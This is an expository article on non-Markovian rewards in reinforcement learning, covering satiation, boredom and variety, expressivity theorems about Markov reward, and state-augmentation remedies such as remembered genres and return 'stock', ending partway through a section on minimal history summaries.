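# Non-Markovian reward: satiation, boredom and variety in trained agents

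## What it means for a reward to ignore history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the standard theory, it depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. Such a reward is called a Markov reward, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied processes whose next step depends only on their current state. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier events.

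The distinction matters because many human preferences depend on what came before. A second pizza in one day gives less pleasure than the first, a song gets dull by the fifth listen, and either may be welcome again next week. For an agent to serve such preferences, some part of the system has to keep track of the past, and researchers disagree about which part.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery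 charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a memoryless policy, since it depends only on the current state. Other policies depend on the history, which is every state and action up to now. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) write the history as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ.

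What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over a run. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Some researchers drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step instead.

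An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is both memoryless and deterministic (it never randomizes), as Ding notes. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite the counterpart for average reward, which holds whenever each such policy ends up in a single set of recurring states. A state offers the same possible futures on every visit, whatever led up to it, so an action that is best on one visit is best on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) starts from the same theorem but repeats the observation that many natural rewards are not Markov, which limits where it applies.

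### Markov and non-Markovian reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a Markov reward depend on the state, the state and action, or the state, action and next state, but never on the history. They focus on Markov rewards partly because economics, psychology and biology already use reward to represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs. A reward defined over whole histories is also hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two genres of music, for example, a twenty-track playlist can follow more than a million different sequences of genres. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) add that Markov rewards have a computational advantage because they suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

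*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) changes the definition of an MDP in only one way, by letting the reward depend on the whole sequence of states so far instead of the latest state alone. In one of its examples, a care robot earns a reward if a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A patient swallowing a pill at noon looks the same whether the last pill was at 4 a.m. or 11:30 a.m., but the robot should be rewarded in the first case and penalized in the second. In a simpler example, the agent is rewarded only the first time it reaches a goal. If it returns to the same state, it should get nothing, so no function of that state alone can give the correct reward both times.

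A reward can depend on history even when the physical world is Markov. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows the outside world to follow a Markov chain while a person's tastes shift with a habit built up by past consumption. The best plan from here may then depend on everything the person has consumed so far.

Whether a reward is Markov also depends on how the designer describes the state. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The pill reward is non-Markovian if the state records only what the patient is doing, and Markov if it also records the time since the last pill.

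### Satiation and its neighbours

Repetition can become unattractive in several ways that people conflate in everyday speech. These differ in what causes the loss of appeal and in whether waiting restores it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Does the value recover with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | A thing is worth less because the person had enough of it lately | Pizza for dinner after pizza for lunch | Yes |
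| Boredom | An activity loses its pull because it no longer surprises or teaches | A waiting-room magazine on the third reading | Not through rest alone; it takes new content, or forgetting |
| Diminishing returns | Each further unit adds less than the one before | A second umbrella | Sometimes; the spare umbrella is no more useful next month |
| Novelty-seeking | A pull towards something because it is new | Ordering a dish one has never tried | No; a dish is new only once |
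| Variety | A preference for a mix over repetition of the single best item | Five different small dishes instead of five plates of the favourite | Does not apply; the preference concerns the whole selection |

Satiation has the most exact model of the five. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models it for recommender systems, which usually treat a user's tastes as fixed. Each item has a satiation level s. After every step the new level is ρ(s + 1) if the user has just had the item and ρs if not, where ρ is the share of satiation that carries over (the model also allows for random noise). The item's reward is b − λs, its base value minus a penalty proportional to satiation. Suppose a song has b = 1, λ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5. If it is played repeatedly, its reward is 1, then 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, falling towards 0.4. If the user then hears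 other songs after a long run of plays, its reward recovers to 0.7 after one, 0.85 after two and 0.925 after three.

Food behaves in a similar way. *Sensory specific satiety* (Wilkinson and Brunstrom, 2016) describes how a food becomes less pleasant as a person eats it, relative to foods the person has not eaten. Its experiments test the prevailing explanation, habituation, which is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* lists at least partial recovery after the stimulus stops among the standard findings, but it also lists effects that last for hours, days or weeks. The "Yes" in the table therefore has exceptions, and a model that resets a song to full value overnight may overstate the recovery.

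Boredom has a different trigger. In *Boredom and curiosity*, Seiler and Dan (2024) describe it as a signal that the current activity no longer yields enough information, much as hunger signals a lack of food. Curiosity is closer to appetite, since it draws a person towards one particular source. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes boredom as a push without a direction and curiosity as a pull with one. This helps to separate boredom from novelty-seeking, because a bored person will settle for almost any change, while a curious one wants to know a certain thing. *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise* reports that people bored during a pleasant experience appear to switch to unpleasant ones, which satiation alone would not explain. The primer also describes boredom as tracking an activity's diminishing returns,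 so it is one mechanism that responds to them.

Satiation can produce variety even when nobody values variety for its own sake. Liu and colleagues model satiation this way and prove that when all items have the same base value and the same satiation dynamics, and nothing is random, the best plan is to cycle through them. When the items differ, the best plan can be less obvious, because it is sometimes better to skip the current favourite and let it recover further. But psychologists have also found that shoppers switch brands even after researchers control for price, design and promotion, and have often explained this by saying that people value change itself. A designer who sees a user switching between genres cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is satiation or a liking for change.

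### A music agent with one state

An example small enough to solve by hand shows where Markov rewards run into difficulty. A music agent plays one track after another in an environment with a single state and two actions, jazz and folk. The listener values a track at 1 if it is the first or if its genre differs from the previous track's, and at 0.4 otherwise. This is a crude model of satiation, in which the listener remembers only the last track and recovers fully after one change of genre.

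Strict alternation is the agent's best policy by the listener's values. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 10, while playing jazz forever is worth 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6.

Suppose the designer wants to convey this with a Markov reward. There is only one state, so the reward can depend only on the action, and the reward function consists of two numbers, r_J for jazz and r_F for folk. Let γ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

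If r_J is greater than r_F, replacing a folk track in position t with jazz raises the return by γᵗ⁻¹(r_J − r_F). Always playing jazz therefore has a higher return than any other playlist, and exceeds the alternation that begins with jazz by γ(r_J − r_F)/(1 − γ²). If r_F is greater, always playing folk is best by the same argument. If both rewards equal r, every playlist has return r/(1 − γ), so alternation ties with always playing jazz and always playing folk. No Markov reward therefore makes alternation strictly best.

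The theorem about memoryless policies gives the same conclusion more directly. A one-state world has only two deterministic memoryless policies, "always jazz" and "always folk", and one of them must be optimal whatever the two rewards are.

Summing the rewards of a fixed-length playlist (two tracks or more), or averaging them per track, does not change the argument. Neither does random noise in the reward, because the agent maximises the expected return. A designer could make one alternating playlist strictly best by rewarding jazz on odd-numbered tracks and folk on even-numbered ones, but that reward would depend on a clock that the state does not contain, so it would no longer be Markov in this world. It would also fail to measure variety. If the second track fails to load, the listener hears jazz followed by jazz, and the agent still receives the full reward for both.

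The tie is the best result a Markov reward can achieve here, but it leaves the agent indifferent between a playlist worth 10 to the listener and one worth 4.6. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will play jazz forever, and will get no training signal that this is a mistake.

The policy also lacks memory. Even if the agent received the listener's true values as its reward, a memoryless policy could not alternate, because it chooses every track with the same probabilities. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin for each track. On average, half the tracks after the first then differ from the one before, so those nine tracks have an average value of 0.7 and the expected return is 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. A complete solution has to give the agent both a reason to alternate and a way to know what it played last.

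### Where the missing memory could go

The missing piece is a single fact, the genre of the last track. There are six main positions on where such memory belongs.

- Critics of Markov reward hold that the standard scheme has no place for it, which counts against the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising a summed reward signal.
- Defenders of the standard scheme put it in the state: once the state includes the last genre, an ordinary Markov reward is enough.
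- Others put it in the reward, by way of a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its own state as events occur and pays accordingly.
- A fourth camp would leave it in the record of the run and score the finished playlist as a whole, so that no single step needs a reward of its own.
- On the view that boredom belongs to the learner, it sits in what the agent has already learned, and a novelty bonus shrinks as things become familiar.
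- Homeostatic theories place it in internal needs with set points, so that the worth of another helping depends on how far the need still is from its target.

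## The case that Markov rewards fall short

In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why the hypothesis matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and if every goal is a matter of maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

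Sutton's wording leaves open what the reward may depend on. If it may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, so the real dispute is about Markov rewards. To satisfy it with history-based rewards, the designer gives every history a utility, and at each step the agent receives the change in utility. Suppose a first apple is worth 1 and a second apple straight after it is worth 0.4. The history has a utility of 1 after the first apple and 1.4 after the second, so the agent receives 1 and then 0.4. Bowling and colleagues describe this construction but point out that it can require remembering the whole run, which a limited agent may be unable to do.

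### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues set up the problem as a thought experiment. A designer, Alice, knows what she wants. A learning agent, Bob, sees only the rewards she sends him. Alice may describe her task in one of three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** She sorts the deterministic memoryless policies into good and bad. Her reward must make every good policy optimal and every bad one worse.
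- **A policy ordering.** She ranks the policies, and may leave some pairs unranked. Her reward must give them values in the same order.
- **A trajectory ordering.** She ranks runs of a fixed length, for example "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or just get to the subgoal in under twenty". The returns must follow her ranking.

The paper's main theorem is that each of the three kinds of task includes at least one task that, in some environment, no Markov reward can express. The paper illustrates this with two environments, each with two states and two actions.

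In the "steady state" example, Bob starts in the left state and never leaves it. Alice accepts only the policy that takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes the second action in both states, because the two differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. The counterexample is valid, but it has no bearing on satiation because Alice's complaint is about something that never happens.

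In the "entailment" example, Bob visits both states, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each. He can take the first action in the left state and the second in the right, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states. But then Bob does equally well by taking the same action everywhere, which Alice wanted to rule out. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where Alice wants Bob to pick any direction and keep moving in it. Each of the four policies she accepts is simple, but no Markov reward makes only those four optimal.

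Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a geometric explanation. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Its value is the sum of those counts weighted by the rewards. One reward function with a cutoff can therefore separate good policies from bad ones only if no blend of the good ones has the same counts as a blend of the bad ones. The entailment example fails this condition because an equal blend of Alice's two good policies takes each action equally often in each state, and so does an equal blend of the two bad ones.

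Miura solves the example with two reward functions and a pass mark for each. At γ = 0.9, the discounted number of times Bob takes the second action must be at least 2 and at most 8. The number is 10 if he always takes it, about 5 if he takes it in only one state, and 0 if he never does. The pass marks apply only to this total, although requiring enough of an action but not too much resembles satiation. If the two actions were eating an apple and eating a banana, six apples in a row followed by bananas forever would give apples a total of about 4.7, which is within the limits even though the diet has little variety.

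Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In polynomial time, a linear program either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, so a designer who can write down the task in one of the three forms can find out whether it is expressible before training anything.

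How much of this applies to variety depends on which of the three forms Alice uses. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem implies that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express, which is too strong. The music agent's one-state world has no such set, because a Markov reward can make either of its two deterministic memoryless policies best, or both. Alternation is not one of those policies, so in that world Alice cannot state her wish for variety as a set of acceptable policies or a policy ordering.

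She can state it as a trajectory ordering, but then she runs into the same problem as with the music agent. Ranking apple-then-banana above apple-then-apple requires a higher reward for the banana than for the apple, but ranking banana-then-apple above banana-then-banana requires a higher reward for the apple.

### The axiom that satiation violates

Abel and colleagues show that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, but they do not characterise all such tasks. Bowling and colleagues give a full characterisation for preferences over histories. They begin with the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to define rational choice under uncertainty, and apply them to histories and lotteries over histories.

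- **Completeness:** for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

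Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, with the value of a lottery equal to the expected utility of its outcomes. Someone who tires of apples can satisfy all four, because the axioms allow any utility for any history, including the utilities above of 1 for one apple and 1.4 for two.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A be the history in which t comes before A. The axiom holds if every step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

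1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

for every A and B, where ~ stands for indifference and the fractions are probabilities. When γ(t) = 1, this means that a fifty-fifty gamble between t·A and B is as good as one between t·B and A. The person has to go through t with the same probability either way and does not mind which continuation it precedes. In general, putting t in front shrinks the difference in value between A and B by the factor γ(t) and changes nothing else about how they compare.

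The reward formula follows in two lines. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Now let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This formula is the familiar return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit it if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The theorem has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

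Satiation breaks the formula at once. Let u(apple) = 1 and u(banana) = 0.9, and write γ for the discount after eating an apple. Then

u(apple, then banana) = 1 + 0.9γ

u(apple, then apple) = 1 + γ

Preferring a banana after the apple requires 0.9γ to be greater than γ. No γ between 0 and 1 satisfies this. At γ = 0 the two sides are equal, because nothing after the apple matters. A negative γ would satisfy the inequality, but it would also reverse every other preference, so a person who had just eaten an apple would prefer a toothache to a banana.

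The same conflict appears without numbers in the memorylessness axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) state in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. It requires that a person who prefers one future to another should still prefer it after any past that leads to the same state. Satiation contradicts this directly, because a person who prefers an apple to a banana can prefer the banana after eating an apple. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memorylessness and the four classical axioms together yield a reward for each transition and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues show that this system is equivalent to their own once γ(t) may exceed 1.

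The problem arises even if the preference does not reverse. Suppose that after one apple, a second apple is worth 0.95, still more than a banana at 0.9. The formula then requires γ = 0.95 to match the value of the second apple and γ = 1 to match the value of the banana. The discrepancy would show up in gambles. A 92% chance of an apple is worth more than a certain banana at the start of the meal (0.92 against 0.9), but less after the first apple (0.874 against 0.9).

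Markov rewards with a variable discount γ can describe one kind of satiation exactly. If an apple makes the person fuller in general, so that all later food loses 5% of its value, then γ(apple) = 0.95. But the person's appetite never returns, because a γ of at most 1 can never raise the value of what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow larger multipliers, so one could try to model recovery by halving the value of the future after each apple and doubling it after each hour of waiting. But the doubling would also apply to someone who had eaten nothing, so ten hours of waiting would make their first apple 1,024 times as good.

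Bowling and colleagues also use their axioms to reinterpret the two counterexamples. The steady state example violates an assumption they make before any axiom, that policies producing identical histories are equally good. The entailment example violates temporal γ-indifference. That violation is less surprising if we read Alice's task as a preference over histories, in this case a simple preference for variety, since she wants the second action after taking the first and the first after taking the second.

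Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find the fifth axiom, memorylessness, reasonable in a Markovian world. They argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. This inference is the weak point, because the facts that predict whether the kitchen can serve another apple need not determine whether anybody wants one. Haskell deliberately separates prediction from preference, and lets a person value the same plan differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one. Such a preference violates the axiom, but it does not look irrational in the way that circular preferences do.

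Bowling and colleagues specify the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, and say explicitly that they neither affirm nor refute it. Critics can cite the result because ordinary appetites fail one of those conditions. But whether an appetite fails depends on how its history is described. A richer description, such as one that records how full the eater is, may satisfy the condition, so defenders can cite the result too.

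### The same restriction in economics

Economists encountered this restriction long before reinforcement learning existed. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans asked when a person's ranking of infinite streams of consumption has a simple recursive form. Haskell credits him with starting the study of such preferences. Under one of his conditions, usually called separability, the way a person ranks two future streams does not depend on what they consume today. Under another, stationarity, the ranking stays the same if both streams are delayed by one period and the same consumption is added at the start of each.

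Combined, they amount to memorylessness for a world without chance: whatever x is, "x, then A" beats "x, then B" exactly when A beats B. The value of a stream then takes the form

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)),

so today's consumption affects the total only through its own immediate utility u(x₁). The function V that combines the two parts does not have to be a weighted sum. Bowling and colleagues get the weighted sum because they also consider lotteries. But even the looser form rules out the apple eater, for whom an apple today changes the ranking of tomorrow's fruit.

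Later economists started from Koopmans's conditions and relaxed them, partly to account for habit. As Haskell notes, raising consumption today may change the habit, so the same plan for tomorrow no longer delivers the same satisfaction. Habit often has the opposite effect to satiation, since it can make people want more of what they are used to. Separability excludes both, because in each case what people consume today changes their tastes tomorrow.

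### Balancing objectives and avoiding risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, take three families of tasks that designers might plausibly want and ask which of those tasks a Markov reward can express. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to identify the best one. They point out that a Markov reward can make any deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. But training on a hard problem seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

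For tasks with several objectives, they show that a single Markov reward can express a way of combining the objectives only if that way is equivalent to a weighted sum. This parallels a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A weighted sum cannot express "maximise whichever objective is doing worst", except in trivial cases. It also cannot express strict priorities, or "get enough of the first, then maximise the second".

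The theorem shows that Markov rewards cannot express a demand for balance on average, which is different from a demand for variety within each run. Suppose an agent cares about whichever of apples and bananas it has had less of. Skalse and Abate remark that its best choice may depend on how much of each it has already received. However, their objectives compare expected totals, so the agent can balance the two fruits without any variety. It could toss a coin once, at the start, and then choose apples forever or bananas forever. With γ = 0.9 and one unit of reward per fruit, each fruit has an expected total of 5, which is the best possible score for the worse-off objective, even though the agent gets only one kind of fruit in each run.

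Constraints also violate a different axiom from satiation. The satiated apple eater violates only the fifth axiom, while constraints violate independence, one of the four classical axioms. Suppose a menu must keep its expected sugar under a limit. Menu A is under the limit and menu B is tastier but slightly over, so A is preferred. If each is mixed half-and-half with a sugar-free menu, both mixtures are under the limit and the one with B is tastier, so it is preferred. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar but abstract example.

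For risk, Skalse and Abate consider a person who would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Economists explain such caution by a concave utility function, one that rises ever more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot make an agent cautious by choosing a new Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the old one. The result holds when γ is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If two Markov rewards rank all those sequences the same way, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor, which rules out logarithms, square roots and the other usual choices. There are exceptions when the environment limits which sequences can occur. In a tree, for instance, no state occurs twice, and the designer can transform the returns freely.

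A concave function is also the usual model of diminishing returns, but the theorem on risk is less relevant to satiation than this suggests. Applying a concave function to the total return can change how gambles are ranked, but not how certain outcomes are ranked, so more is still better. To favor variety, each good needs its own concave curve. If n apples are worth ln(1 + n), and n bananas likewise, then four apples are worth about 1.6 and two of each about 2.2. A Markov reward for eating fruit cannot make two of each beat both four apples and four bananas. This follows from the same simple argument about sequences that applied to Alice's alternating sequences, without the theorem on risk.

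Aversion to risk can look like a taste for variety. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An observer would see it switch every time, but it switches only to make the total predictable. If the first number were fixed in advance, it would choose 1.

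The third family consists of what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start." An ordinary reward can express this task in any one known environment, since the designer can list the states from which there is no way back. No single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Modal tasks have little to do with satiation, which depends on what the agent has already had.

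The results on balance and risk matter in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, most methods that infer a reward from human behaviour or judgements assume that it is Markov. If people's preferences are not Markov, these methods will still return a reward function, but it will be the wrong one. Skalse and Abate leave open how much harm this error can do.

### Objectives with different discount rates

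The results so far concern preferences that are non-Markov from the start. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that history can also matter when a designer adds up objectives that are each Markov.

His example is a procrastinator who chooses every day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

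| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the next day the agent faces the same table, so the best plan is again to play first. It postpones work day after day and ends up with the worst option, worth 1.00. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

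Pitis turns the example into an impossibility theorem. He requires that the combined preference satisfy the classical axioms, that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow, that the combination be indifferent whenever every objective is, and that each objective affect the combination. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no Markov combination meets all these conditions, because it would have to discount the future at several rates at once. Pitis instead lets the weight of each objective shrink over time by its own discount factor. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

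Pitis concludes that repeated play should not earn a reward, which sounds like satiation but works differently. The weight of play falls each day, whether the agent plays or works, and does not recover when the agent abstains. Under satiation, it would fall only when the agent played and would recover with abstinence. The theorem also does not apply to the apple eater, who may discount apples and bananas at the same rate. With equal discount factors, a Markov combination exists, but it is an ordinary weighted sum that does not reward variety.

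Real satiation appears in Pitis's work only in a later numerical example, in which the agent's preferences shift over ten days towards occasional play. Play then gives a reward of 0.5 if the agent has not played in the last N − 1 days, and nothing otherwise. In his simulations, the agent eventually settles into playing every ten days. This reward drops after consumption and recovers with time, and the others do neither. Pitis writes this history-dependent reward in by hand rather than deriving it from his axioms.

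## The case that enough memory in the state repairs them

The agent in Pitis's last example earns 0.5 for play only after a long enough break. Like the reward for the pills, this reward becomes Markov if the state includes enough history, in this case how long ago the agent last played. Defenders of Markov rewards generalise from cases like this. They think the results in the previous section show that designers can leave too much out of the state, but give no reason to abandon summed reward.

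Their remedy is state augmentation, which means adding a summary of the history to the state. The summary has to meet two conditions:

- The old summary, the latest action and the physical states before and after it determine the new summary.
- The summary, the physical state and the action determine the reward.

If m is such a summary and s is the physical state, then the pair (s, m) is the state of an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward. The theorem about memoryless policies applies again, so some optimal policy depends only on (s, m). The complete history meets both conditions, so every history-dependent reward has at least one such summary.

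A summary much smaller than the full history is often enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, adding one bit that records whether a request is still open makes this reward Markov.

In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) proposed the reward bundle, a general device of this kind. Bowling and colleagues describe it as a finite state machine that defines an otherwise non-Markov reward. They note that a designer can include the machine in the state even though the physical world would be Markov without it.

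### One remembered genre

The music agent needs to remember only the genre of the last track. Its world then has three states instead of one:

| Last track | Reward for playing jazz | Reward for playing folk |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 |
| Jazz | 0.4 | 1 |
| Folk | 1 | 0.4 |

These rewards are the listener's true values, and they are Markov in the enlarged state. The best policy alternates jazz and folk and earns 1 per track, while the best memoryless policy in the one-state world, a coin flip, earns 0.7 per track on average after the first. With γ = 0.9, repeating a genre once and then alternating is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, compared with 10 for strict alternation, so the agent now has a reason not to repeat a genre.

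Remembering the last genre also works better than the clock-based reward when something goes wrong. If a folk track fails to load, the last track the listener heard is still jazz, so the agent tries folk again.

Adding memory to the state also removes the conflict with the memorylessness axiom, because the axiom applies only to pasts that lead to the same state. Once the state records what the apple eater has just eaten, the designer can reward the first and second apples differently.

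### Keeping a running total

For some goals, the only thing the agent needs to remember is how much reward it has collected. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add this total to the state in a form they call stock. After each reward r, the stock c changes to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the stock is its starting value plus all the rewards so far. Suppose each apple gives a reward of 1 and the agent should collect exactly three. The designer starts the stock at −3 and scores its final value x by f(x) = −|x|, so zero is best. The stock rises to −2, −1 and 0 as the agent collects apples, and then it should stop. The same trained agent can collect one or two apples instead if the designer starts the stock at −1 or −2. Without the stock, each number of apples would need its own reward function,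 and perhaps its own agent.

The division by γ is there to handle discounting. Let Gₜ be the discounted return still to come after t steps. Then

cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ.

The left side is the current stock plus what the agent can still earn. The right side is the sum of the starting stock and the return for the whole run, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of the agent's options. If the agent brings the left side to zero, it also brings the whole run to its target.

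For example, let γ = 0.5, let the target be 0.25, and suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1 once, at any step. The stock starts at −0.25 and becomes −0.5 and then −1 while the agent waits. If the agent collects the reward on the third step, the stock becomes (−1 + 1)/0.5 = 0. The discounted value of the reward is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, which equals the target.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn such a goal into a Markov reward over state and stock. The scoring function f has to satisfy f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0) for some α between 0 and 1, which means that shrinking all the totals by the factor γ must not change how f ranks them. Runs that never end also require f to have a bounded slope. The reward for each step is then

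αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0).

For f(x) = −|x|, α equals γ and the formula simplifies to |c| − |c + r|, which is how much closer to zero the latest reward moves the stock. With a target of three apples, each of the first three gives 1 and the fourth gives −1.

Keeping a separate stock for each good can produce variety. In the previous section, n apples were worth ln(1 + n), as were n bananas, and no Markov reward for eating fruit could make two of each earn more than four of one kind. A reward that also depends on the two stocks can do this over a meal of fixed length without discounting. It pays 0.69 for the first apple, then 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22, and the same for bananas. After one apple, a banana therefore earns more than another apple, and the best four-fruit meal has two of each.

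With discounting, the logarithm fails the condition on f. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the restriction might disappear if the memory held the discounted total and the current discount γᵗ as separate numbers.

Stock does not model recovery, however. The agent divides the stock by γ at every step, so older rewards weigh more than recent ones. At γ = 0.9, an apple from ten steps ago counts for 2.9 and the latest apple for 1.1. Stock suits quotas and diminishing returns, but modeling satiation that wears off requires a memory that fades, because last week's apples should hardly count today.

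### Experiments with stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network agent called DηN, which takes the stock as an extra input and predicts the full distribution of returns, not just the average. In a four-by-four grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. The agent had to produce eight totals, from −8 to 7, with γ = 0.997. Across 30 training runs, its average miss was at most 0.15 for every target. For example, it produced 4.98 for a target of 5 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In a second grid with γ = 0.5 and only a positive reward, it hit all five targets to two decimal places by waiting for the right moment to collect the reward.

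The harder test was the Atari game Pong, where the agent gains a point when it scores and loses one when its opponent does. Instead of winning by as much as possible, the agent had to finish with a given discounted total:

| Target | Average total |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

One trained agent came close to every target except 4, where Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect it had too little useful training data.

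The result depended on shortening the episodes and rewriting the stock values in recorded games. Episodes lasted 25 seconds instead of thirty minutes because discounting made later points almost irrelevant to the total. A point after one minute would have changed it by only 0.07. The ball moves the same way whatever the stock is, so with rewritten stock values the agent can learn about many stocks from one recorded rally. The researchers could not reproduce the results without this "stock editing".

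In another grid experiment, closer to satiation, the agent had to collect a minimum amount of reward and then reach an exit as fast as possible. For a minimum of 1, the best policy takes at most 8 steps, but the agent took 11.6 on average and collected 1.41. When the designers made the penalty for falling short ten times larger, it collected 3.38. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the excess to small errors in the predicted returns, which a heavy penalty magnifies. So an agent with the right memory and objective can still take too much if its estimates are imprecise.

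### The smallest memory that is enough

Haskell approaches the problem from the other end. He starts with the full history and throws away whatever makes no difference to the person's preferences. Two histories merge if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them under every plan for the future.
- They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

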